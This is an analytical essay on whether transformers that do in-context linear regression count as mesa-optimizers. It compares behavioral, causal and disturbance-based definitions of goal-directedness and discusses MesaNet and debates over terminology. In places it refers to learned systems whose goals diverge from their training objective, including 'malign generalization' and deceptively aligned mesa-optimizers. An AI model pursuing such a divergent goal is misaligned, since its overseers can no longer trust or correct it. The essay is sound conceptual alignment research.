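Later work bears on that gap. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network processes several possible sequences of moves, with information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, and argues that learned priors can override look-ahead. If so, a network may contain a search-like process that does not determine its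 final move.

A regression prompt with several equally good answers shows how these systems differ from a stack of gradient steps. Suppose the only example has input $(1, 1)$ and label 2. The weights $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both fit it perfectly, just as both Sokoban routes reach the target. Gradient descent from zero always changes both weights by the same amount, so it approaches $(1, 1)$ without evaluating either of the other two. The weights $(1, 1)$ also fit perfectly, whereas combining half of one Sokoban route with half of another may lead into a wall. Squared error on a linear model has no separate valleys to choose between, so a network can do well on it without learning to compare options.

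## Behavioral and intentional-stance readings

Researchers applying the explicit-objective criterion have to look inside a network for an objective and a search, and both are hard to identify in the regression networks. Several other definitions do not require an explicit objective. Some are based on how well a goal predicts a system's behavior, and others on how the system responds when something changes.

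### Predicting a system from a goal

Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what a system will do. The observer treats the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and expects it to act on them sensibly. An observer taking the physical stance instead predicts from the laws of physics and the system's makeup. In Dennett's view, people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior, whatever the system is like inside.

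Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while a wish to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The intentional stance suits a game-playing computer much better. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, plays Go at a high level even without tree search. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. An observer can therefore ascribe a goal to this network without finding any search in it.

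The regression networks are harder to predict this way. In the earlier example, the inputs are 1 and 2, the labels are 2 and 3, and the query is 3. An observer who assumes that the network wants the lowest squared error on the examples will expect a prediction of 4.8. A network with one layer predicts 2.4, one with two layers predicts 3.6, and one with three predicts 4.2. The observer is right about the direction of the changes but wrong about each value, while the formula for a gradient step gives every value exactly.

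With inputs of 3 and 6 and the same labels, the gradient steps overshoot. The observer expects 1.6, but one layer gives 7.2 and two layers give −18. The formula again predicts both outputs exactly.

Deeper networks whose predictions come close to least squares fit the goal of low squared error much better. But least squares also has a short formula, so an observer can describe such a network about as briefly by saying that it multiplies $X^\top y$ by the inverse of $X^\top X$ as by saying that it wants a low squared error. The network is therefore more like the thermostat than like AlphaGo's network, since there is no short formula for choosing good Go moves.

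### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between the two stances into a calculation. A device description maps the system's inputs directly to its outputs. An agent description consists of a utility function, which scores outcomes, and the assumption that the system usually takes an action that is best for that function. The observer considers many possible devices and many possible agents, each with some prior weight. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the average probabilities that the devices and the agents give to the observed behavior. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

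$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The prior weights can favor simple descriptions, for instance by halving the weight for every extra bit of length.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each move of a device depends on its last move and the content of the cell in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability under each description, so a lower number means a better fit.

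| Behavior | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight route, the difference amounts to odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favored an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. The triangle that turns at walls is better described as simply reacting to the cell in front of it than as wanting to avoid walls.

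This method classifies a one-layer regression network as a device rather than an agent. The agents in the experiment pick a best action most of the time and otherwise choose at random among the rest. If the utility is low squared error, the layer almost never gives the best answer, so its output counts as noise under the agent description, while the gradient formula predicts it exactly.

For a network deep enough to reach the least-squares answer, both descriptions fit and the result depends on the prior. Orseau and colleagues discuss two priors. If the prior ignores computing time, describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, because the device can include a general program for pursuing goals. If the prior penalizes slow computation, the penalty for planning time applies to devices but not to agents, and almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate,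 they suggest penalizing long utility functions more heavily. They call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much a goal improves on random guessing. They first need to know how a system with a given utility function $U$ would behave if it were only partly competent. For each level of expected utility, they take the most random policy that achieves it. When there is a single decision $d$ in a situation $s$, this policy has the form

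$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more competent system and $\beta = 0$ means random choice. If there are $n$ options and the system's actual policy is $\pi$, its maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

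Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is equally unlikely to be an accident.

To apply the measure to the regression example, suppose an observer allows for only five predictions: 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8. Each prediction implies a weight, and the prediction's utility is the negative squared error of that weight on the two examples. The one-layer network always predicts 2.4 and scores about 0.06. The two-layer network scores about 0.57. A network with enough layers to reach 4.8 scores the maximum of 1.61.

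This fits the intuition that more gradient steps make a better optimizer. But a network that gets 4.8 by dividing 8 by 5 also scores 1.61, since MEG depends only on the policy. An image classifier that picks the right one of ten labels 90 percent of the time also scores high for accuracy, at about 1.76 out of 2.30, although Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count classifiers as optimizers.

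The score also depends heavily on the utility function. The one-layer network scores 0.06 when measured against low squared error, which makes it barely goal-directed. On the same evidence, it scores 1.61 and counts as completely goal-directed when measured against $8w - 5w^2$, the objective that a single step from zero fully maximizes.

MacDermott and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of optimal agents in each version. Goal-directedness towards the actual reward fell as the task became easier, because success was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But when they searched over many utility functions, the score stayed high. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only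 those squares predicted their behavior better than the actual reward did.

If the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A similar problem arises for a regression network, because its prediction affects nothing except its own score.

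### Whether the network would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues' definition considers only what a system does. Such a method may classify a rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent, because the rock reduces the flow as well as a designed plug. They also point out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behavior is already too short for a goal to compress.

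They propose a causal test instead, which defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, but a mouse that usually finds cheese on the right would start going left if the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had a chance to learn this.

In the formal version, every variable $V$ in a causal model has a mechanism $\tilde V$, which fixes how $V$ depends on its causes. For the mouse's choice $D$, the mechanism is its decision rule. For its utility $U$, the mechanism determines where the cheese is likely to be. $D$ is a decision and $U$ is its utility if changes in $\tilde U$ affect $\tilde D$ in the following way:

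- $\tilde D$ still responds to $\tilde U$ when nothing that $U$ normally affects responds to $U$ any longer. This identifies what the agent values for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
- $\tilde D$ stops responding to $\tilde U$ when $D$ no longer has any effects. This excludes things that change along with their surroundings for some other reason.

For a regression network, $D$ is the prediction and $U$ is its score when compared with the query's label. If the scoring used the negative of the label instead, a trained network with frozen weights would predict as before, so it isn't an agent. Retraining under the new scoring would reverse the sign of its answers, so the network together with its training process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about thermostats, whose designers would have built them differently if the heater cooled the room, and about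 most reinforcement learning policies.

The network adapts to a new regression weight in every prompt, so doubling the labels in the examples doubles the prediction. But it is responding to its data and not to the effects of its predictions. If the examiner gave every prediction the same score, the network would still fit the examples exactly as before. The requirement about $D$ having no effects rules this out.

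The test also separates two kinds of gradient-descent program. A program that receives a loss function and differentiates it passes, because it will move its weight differently for a different loss and leave the weight alone if the loss doesn't depend on it. A loop with a built-in derivative for squared error fails, because it behaves the same whatever the loss is. This is close to nostalgebraist's distinction between a general procedure and a fixed formula, but Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't depend on whether anything inside the program represents the loss. Their test is stricter than the 2019 definition in one respect, because it would usually exclude the Sokoban networks as well. A frozen network that has learned to push boxes would probably not relearn the game if its push actions pulled the boxes instead.

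The answer depends on which variables the model includes. If a researcher leaves out the real utility variable but keeps some of its causes, the procedure labels those causes as utilities. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on this choice of variables. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on their definition, and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

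### Recovering from disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimizing system. A group of people building a house is a strong one, since they will rebuild a wall if somebody removes it overnight. Billiard balls on a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all end up.

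Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2 - 2)^2$. If someone changes the current estimate to 1.8 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back toward the square root of two. A negative value would send it to minus the square root of two, the other minimum. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. For gradient descent in general, Flint assumes that the computer keeps its current best estimate at a known place in memory and defines the target as the states in which that place holds the right answer.

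The label-updating networks have no such place for the regression weight, and this changes the result. Consider first an ordinary program that stores $w$ and applies the rule $w \leftarrow 0.5w + 0.8$. If someone adds $\delta$ to the weight, the next step gives

$$0.5(w + \delta) + 0.8 = (0.5w + 0.8) + 0.5\,\delta .$$

The disturbance halves at every step, and the weight still approaches 1.6.

The constructed network stores two residuals, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a running prediction $p$ for the query, which it keeps with the sign reversed. As long as the query stays out of the keys and values, each layer computes

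$$p \leftarrow p + 0.3\,(r_1 + 2r_2), \qquad r_1 \leftarrow r_1 - 0.1\,(r_1 + 2r_2), \qquad r_2 \leftarrow r_2 - 0.2\,(r_1 + 2r_2).$$

The corrections depend only on the residuals. If someone changes $p$, later layers still add the same amounts, so the error stays in the prediction permanently.

A disturbance to a residual affects later layers, but they don't undo it. Lowering the second residual from 1.4 to 0.4 after one layer has the same effect from then on as lowering the second label from 3 to 2 while leaving the implied weight at 0.8. The network then approaches a weight of 1.2, the least-squares solution for labels of 2 and 2. The table shows the predictions when each disturbance happens after the first step.

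| Steps after the disturbance | No disturbance | Program: weight raised to 1.8 | Network: prediction raised to 5.4 | Network: second residual lowered to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.95 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.875 | 7.5 | 3.45 |
| Limit | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 3.6 |

If nobody interferes, the program and the network give the same prediction after every step, for every prompt. But when the stored estimate is disturbed, only the program returns to the right answer. So although Flint's test requires no explicit objective, it isn't purely behavioral, because it depends on which quantities a system stores and how it uses them.

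The network can correct one kind of disturbance, in which both residuals and the prediction change together. If they are set to 0.2, −0.6 and 5.4, the values for a weight of 1.8, the prediction then goes to 5.1 and 4.95, just as in the program. One could argue that this is enough, since Flint does not require a system to withstand every disturbance, but the disturbance has to make three matching changes to three separate tokens, and almost any other interference alters the final answer.

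A more generous defense enlarges the target set. Flint allows many target states, since a tree that loses a branch still grows to full height, but with a different shape. One could define the network's target as every state with $r_1 + 2r_2 = 0$, where the layers have nothing left to correct. The network moves towards this set after any of the disturbances in the table. However, the set includes states with every possible prediction, 7.8 as well as 4.8. The network would count as an optimizing system, but its target would no longer be a good prediction.

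The verdict also varies with the prompt and the depth. With inputs of 3 and 6, a disturbance to the weight becomes 3.5 times as large at every step, so even the program that stores the weight has no stable target. A one-layer network has no later layer to correct a disturbance. Flint gives a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system. Regression transformers are also feed-forward, but the calculation shows that a feed-forward network can qualify, because a stack of layers that stored and revised the weight itself would do so until its layers ran out.

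Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give a system a new target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a label does this to the program, moving the target weight from 1.6 to 1.2. But changing the −1 in the network's value matrix to +1 makes the implied weight follow $w \leftarrow 1.5w - 0.8$, so it moves away from 1.6, whichever side it starts on. In Flint's terms, the network then has no target, although the change seemed to reverse its objective.

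### The reply about trivial objectives

The main advantage of the behavioral measures is that researchers can use them without understanding a network's internals. MacDermott and colleagues need to be able to run different policies in the system's environment, but they consider behavioral approaches more tractable for now because research on network internals is still at an early stage.

Attributing a goal to a system can also help predict its behavior when nothing in the system represents that goal. Knowing that a tree grows as if to catch more sunlight helps predict how it will grow, whether or not anything in the tree represents sunlight. Conversely, an explicit objective can be a poor guide to behavior. A planner may score its plans by expected reward and still get little reward in an unfamiliar place because its learned model of the world is wrong there. A defender of the structural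 view can answer that someone who knows how the planner works would at least know to expect this failure, while someone who has only seen the planner succeed would not know when it will stop succeeding.

Hubinger and colleagues object that even a brick has a behavioral objective, namely to behave as it does. They expect optimizers to have more meaningful objectives, because an optimizer selects its outputs for a purpose. But they add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Their argument therefore allows for systems that pursue coherent objectives without searching.

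Requiring simplicity or predictive gain largely answers the objection about bricks. The trivial objective has to spell out everything the system does, so for Orseau and colleagues it is no shorter than a device description and gains nothing. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer exclude utility functions that depend on the system's own actions, and mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative. Their measure also scores a brick zero if it has only one option, since $\log 1 = 0$. The other two accounts don't need such a requirement. Kenton and colleagues' test requires a system to adapt, which a brick doesn't do, and Flint rules out the bottle cap because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Nostalgebraist's complaint that any program would count as an optimizer fails against these definitions for the same reasons.

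But triviality was only one reason for a structural definition. A measure that uses only behavior in training must give the same score to two models that behave identically in training and diverge later. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the situations in which they measure a system. Even two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different places. The researchers suggest that analyzing the learned algorithm could be more reliable in new situations, if anyone could do it.

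Predictive gain also does not always single out one objective. An observer can predict the one-layer network perfectly either as fully maximizing one objective or as taking a single step on squared error. Both descriptions are short, so which one is simpler may depend on the language the observer uses to write them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition of MacDermott and colleagues, but it also argues that methods that look for goals in a model's internal states have trouble distinguishing systems with goals from those without. If that is right, the 2019 definition has a version of the same problem.

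## Whether the label stretches the original concept

The 2019 concept also requires a mesa-optimizer to arise from training on some task. The regression networks are hard to judge by this condition too, because their designers trained them on a task that amounts to learning from examples.

### Networks trained to learn

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization by task. In meta-optimization, the task is itself optimization, as when engineers train a system to tune gradient descent. They accept that the resulting model is a kind of learned optimizer but treat it as a separate subject. A mesa-optimizer can be trained on any task, and it optimizes only because doing so helps it perform that task.

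Yet the same paper names meta-learning research as the closest existing thing to mesa-optimizers, because researchers can also do meta-learning through mesa-optimization. One of its examples is the network in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, which handled very varied environments without retraining. That paper concluded that the network must contain a learning procedure of its own. So training on many tasks doesn't trigger the exclusion unless the tasks themselves consist of optimizing.

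The 2022 regression networks probably pass this test, because they fit the examples as a means to good predictions. Their training loss measures error on the query, not on the examples. For the prompt with inputs 1 and 2, labels 2 and 3, and a query of 3, least squares predicts 4.8. If the labels are noisy and the true weight is 1.5, the correct answer is 4.5, and training penalizes a prediction of 4.8. Over many noisy prompts, a network does better if it fits the examples less closely than least squares does, as in ridge regression. Hagiwara's 2026 transformer is closer to the excluded case, because it learned to output the least-squares estimate itself, which is the solution to an optimization problem.

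Someone could still label the levels differently without changing the computation. If the small linear predictor $w$ is the model that does the task, the forward pass is the base optimizer that fits it, and the training of the transformer is a meta-optimizer one level up. In the revised version of their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues class their 2022 work as "explicit metalearning" and write that the training regime "forced" in-context learning to appear.

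#### An earlier dispute about the same problem

AI safety researchers argued over a similar case in 2020, in the comments on Adam Scholl's forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. The post discussed networks trained by reinforcement learning on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. With their weights frozen, the networks first tried the options and then kept choosing the best one.

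Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any good policy for a bandit problem has to depend on past rewards. He considered the result "~zero evidence" that the weights encoded a search algorithm. Hubinger agreed that it wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimization, because it revealed nothing about the models' internal structure. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, which had described the same line of research as the closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

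The two statements are compatible if "closest" means that mesa-optimizers are likely to appear in such training, not that anyone had found one there. But the participants also disagreed about what "search" meant. Shah reported that people he talked to understood the word differently and disagreed about how closely to tie mesa-optimization to it. Scholl joked that he had become a "search panpsychist", while another commenter wouldn't normally have applied the word to a bandit algorithm that updates its estimates.

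Shah's objection is weaker against the single-layer and looped linear networks, because their weights show how they fit the examples. It still applies to behavioral results about deeper networks. Any network that does well on regression prompts has to use the examples, so good performance alone doesn't show that the network contains an optimizer.

#### What changed with next-token training

The 2023 experiments replaced the explicit regression task with next-token prediction. This fits the 2019 description better because predicting a sequence does not appear to be an optimization task.

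The designers still chose data that made fitting a model useful, because each linear sequence followed its own random matrix. If every sequence had followed the same matrix, training could have stored it in the weights, and the network would have had nothing to fit. The variety of the sequences therefore served much of the same purpose as the labeled examples had in 2022.

The change addresses the objection that the networks were trained on in-context regression, but not the objection that the researchers arranged for in-context regression to be useful. The second objection doesn't disqualify the networks. Hubinger and colleagues expected that producing a mesa-optimizer with 2019 technology would probably require an artificial setup, and they didn't say that such a setup would keep the result from counting as one. The artificial setup does make the networks weaker evidence about what ordinary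 training produces.

### Two versions of one paper

The meaning of "mesa-optimization" also shifted between versions of the 2023 paper. Its original abstract, which von Oswald and colleagues still used for a workshop in 2024, describes mesa-optimization as a learned process in which the model constructs "an internal learning objective" and then finds the solution through optimization. The abstract attributes the strong performance of transformers to an architectural bias towards this process.

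The revised abstract refers to "a subsidiary learning algorithm" that arises from training on next-token prediction, but it doesn't use the word "mesa-optimization". In the body of the paper, von Oswald and colleagues say they use "mesa-optimizer" to stress that the model acquired the mechanism in training rather than by design. They also limit their explanation of in-context learning to the settings they studied.

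The original wording keeps more of the 2019 definition because it describes a learned process that optimizes an objective inside the model. It doesn't state that the model represents the objective explicitly, although "construction" suggests something like that. That suggestion was probably too strong, since researchers have shown only that the networks assemble the data for an objective.

The revised wording is easier to defend because it keeps the claim that training produced the mechanism, which nobody disputes. But training also produces the edge detectors in an image classifier, which are not optimizers, so this origin can justify only the prefix "mesa". To justify "optimizer", the revised paper argues that the mechanism uses gradients to reduce a squared-error loss. That would satisfy someone who counts any gradient-based procedure as optimization, but it does not show that the mechanism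 explicitly represents its objective, as the definition requires.

The revised paper also uses "mesa-optimizer" for a mechanism that spans several layers, which it describes as adapting the model, while the 2019 paper uses the term for the whole network. The difference matters little for a network that only does regression. But in a large language model, a small regression circuit might be one mechanism among thousands, and calling the whole model an optimizer because of it would be misleading.

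### A solver that engineers built in

Researchers have since applied the name to a mechanism that engineers designed, rather than one that training found. The 2023 mesa-layer solves a penalized least-squares problem exactly. The algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues had proposed for deep networks would need infinitely many linear attention layers to do the same. The original mesa-layer had to process a sequence one item at a time, which made it slow to train, and it couldn't be trained with a mechanism for forgetting old items. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) removed both limits and used the new layer in language models with up to a billion parameters.

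The new layer keeps two running sums. For each token with key $k$ and value $v$, it updates them by

$$G \leftarrow \gamma\, G + \beta\, v k^\top, \qquad H \leftarrow \gamma\, H + \beta\, k k^\top ,$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much of the past it keeps and $\beta$ how strongly it writes the new item. For a query $q$ it then returns

$$G\,(H + \Lambda)^{-1} q ,$$

where $\Lambda$ sets the penalty on large entries in the fitted model.

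In the regression example, the keys are 1 and 2 and the values are 2 and 3. Without forgetting, $G$ is 8 and $H$ is 5. For a query of 3 and a negligible penalty, the layer returns $8 \cdot \tfrac{3}{5} = 4.8$, the least-squares prediction. If the layer halves the first example's weight when the second arrives, $G$ becomes 7 and $H$ becomes 4.5. The prediction falls to about 4.67, closer to the 4.5 that the second example alone would give.

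The layer solves $(H + \Lambda)z = q$ by the conjugate gradient method instead of inverting the matrix directly. The method improves an estimate of $z$ in steps, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. With no steps, $z$ stays equal to the query, and the layer reduces to linear attention with forgetting, which would return 24 in the example.

Unlike the small regression networks, the layer can also check its progress. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the models with 30 steps per query, then let the solver stop once its error fell below a threshold. With a threshold of $10^{-4}$, the billion-parameter model averaged about nine steps and predicted text as well as before.

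In one respect, MesaNet is a clearer case of internal search than the networks it is named after. But its solver improves an adjusted query, using an equation that contains only the keys and the penalty, and never scores a candidate for the fitted model. The designers derived the formula for the least-squares solution by hand, so nostalgebraist's objection to built-in formulas applies even though they wrote down the layer's objective.

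#### Whether the name fits

The 2019 paper describes such a design almost exactly. Among the ways to make mesa-optimizers less likely, Hubinger and colleagues list "hard-coded optimization", where the learned algorithm supplies only the objective and programmers supply the optimization algorithm. They reason that the more optimization an architecture performs explicitly, the less the model gains by learning to optimize on its own. On this account, MesaNet is an alternative to mesa-optimization rather than an instance of it.

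Hubinger and colleagues' discussion of TreeQN suggests that a built-in optimizer is not a mesa-optimizer in the full sense, although their definition could be read literally to include one. On that reading, if MesaNet's solver counts as an optimizer, every MesaNet that training could find is an optimizer, and so a mesa-optimizer. But they call TreeQN, an agent with a built-in tree search, an optimizer "by design", and contrast it with a similar algorithm that training might find. The contrast would be pointless if a built-in optimizer counted as a mesa-optimizer in the full sense.

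The best defense of the name is that training still determines part of the objective. *MesaNet* relates the layer to the 2019 concept because training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". Training sets the matrices that turn tokens into keys and values, the rules for forgetting, and the strength of the penalty. The resulting problems differ considerably between heads in the same model. In most layers, one or two heads have equations that get harder to solve as the sequence gets longer, while the other heads' equations stay easy.

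This defense works for only part of the objective, because the designers chose squared error for every head. The name "mesa-layer" is best understood as a reference to the hypothesis that inspired the layer. On his website, von Oswald likewise describes MesaNet as growing out of the work on mesa-optimization.

The layer's success provides little support for that hypothesis. The 2023 paper argued that adding the layer would be another way to verify it, because the layer should improve ordinary transformers if they contain mesa-optimizers of the proposed kind. But a least-squares solver could help a network just as much if the network had no such process before. The results are also mixed. The billion-parameter MesaNet matched a comparable transformer in average text prediction, but scored 41.8 percent against the transformer's 52.3 percent on tasks that require recalling information from the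 prompt.

### Objectives about the real world

One reader in the 2022 forum exchange accepted that the regression networks technically contain an optimization process but thought this missed the point. Discussions of mesa-optimizers mostly concern systems that predict what their outputs would do in the world and rank those outputs by the results. Reducing squared error on a few examples involves neither step, so on this view most of what people have written about optimizers doesn't apply to the networks.

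LawrenceC replied that the 2019 definition doesn't require an optimizer to consider real-world consequences. He added that such a requirement would exclude too much, including the base optimizer, because ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss on its data, and the loss doesn't measure what happens in the world. He agreed that the regression networks don't seek power or plan for consequences, so he didn't treat them as direct evidence that transformers contain systems that do.

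The wording of the 2019 paper supports him. Hubinger and colleagues write that optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world are "of particular concern", which implies that other kinds of optimizer exist. They allow the options an optimizer searches through to be just outputs, and one of their examples is an algorithm that finds a path through a maze. They also suggest that mesa-optimizers could appear in generative adversarial networks, which produce data such as images.

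The objection is therefore better as a warning about what to infer from the label than as an argument that these networks aren't mesa-optimizers. Reducing squared error within a forward pass doesn't imply that a network plans. But the reply to the objection doesn't address whether the networks have an explicit objective, as the definition requires, and they can lack one even if the definition doesn't require goals about the world.

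### Proposals for other terms

Some researchers responded to the confusion by dividing the concept. Demski built on the distinction he drew in *Selection vs Control*, later using "mesa-search" for a learned system that searches internally and "mesa-control" for one that steers towards an outcome without searching. A mesa-controller could resemble a rocket that models its surroundings and represents its target but follows a policy worked out in advance. Such a system could have an explicit objective and still not meet the 2019 definition, because it does not search.

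These terms fit some of the networks better than others. A looped linear network that keeps correcting its residuals could be called mesa-search, on a generous reading of "search". Neither term fits a single layer well, since it applies its formula once and doesn't steer anything. Demski also used the word "mesa-learning", which seems to fit the whole group best. Nobody disputes that the networks learn from their prompts or that training gave them this ability, and the word doesn't imply a stored objective. But it would also cover networks that count state transitions, so calling a network a mesa-learner doesn't imply that it optimizes anything.

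Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) that the definition excludes the cases people most want to discuss. Humans are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers, but he thought most human optimization is implicit. He thought someone who listed all available actions, scored each one and picked the best would qualify, but someone walking around or looking for food mostly wouldn't.

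Barnett's other example was a small feed-forward network trained to collect keys and open chests. It might learn just to move towards the nearest key. If it kept collecting keys where they were useless, an observer would say that it had the wrong goal, even though it performed no search. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization" for systems that keep their abilities in new situations but use them towards a bad outcome.

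In the discussion that followed, one of the 2019 paper's authors separated two claims that the term combines. The first is that trained systems are optimizers, which he was happy to drop. The second is that a system's own goal can differ from the criterion that training used to select it. He usually had this second claim in mind when he talked about mesa-optimizers, and he regretted that no word referred to it alone.

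Research on in-context gradient descent is almost entirely about the claim he was willing to drop, that a trained network runs an optimization algorithm, and not about whether the network has a goal of its own. The regression networks also aren't examples of malign generalization. When they overshoot on large inputs, they are losing the ability to do the task, not competently pursuing a different goal.

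### Broad and narrow usage

Popular descriptions have mostly defined mesa-optimization broadly. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) introduces a mesa-optimizer as "an optimizer one level down from you". EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, describes mesa-optimization as a case where the output of an optimizer, often a neural network, contains the machinery "to carry out optimization or to exhibit agency". The first description keeps the relation between levels but leaves "optimizer" undefined. The second would include an agent that performs no optimization, which the 2019 definition excludes.

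Using the label broadly has advantages. It lets researchers study mesa-optimization in small networks whose weights they can read, and it connects a speculative concept to experiments. It also avoids relying on a definition that may exclude humans and some ordinary gradient-descent programs. Without a shared term, safety researchers might have paid less attention to the regression results, and the people who produced those results might not have engaged with the 2019 paper.

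Readers can mistake a finding under the broad meaning for one under the narrow meaning. The statement "transformers become mesa-optimizers" is defensible if it means that training installs an iterative fitting procedure. Readers who know the 2019 definition will take it to mean that the network searches for options that score well on an objective stored inside it. They may then expect that someone could locate, read and perhaps replace that objective, but the linear regression networks have no separate component to read. The broad meaning also has no obvious limit, since people can describe nearly any attention layer as solving some regression problem.

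If the label is reserved for networks that meet the strict definition, an engineer knows to look for an explicit objective inside them, and failing to find one counts against the label. However, the category then has few confirmed members, since even the Sokoban networks may not qualify. Barnett also objected that a definition this strict could lead researchers to overlook systems that behave as if they had goals but don't store them explicitly.

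Describing the regression networks as "learned networks whose layers reproduce gradient steps on squared error" avoids most of the problems with calling them mesa-optimizers. This description is accurate for the single-layer networks under any of the definitions, and it doesn't imply that anything inside them represents the error they reduce.
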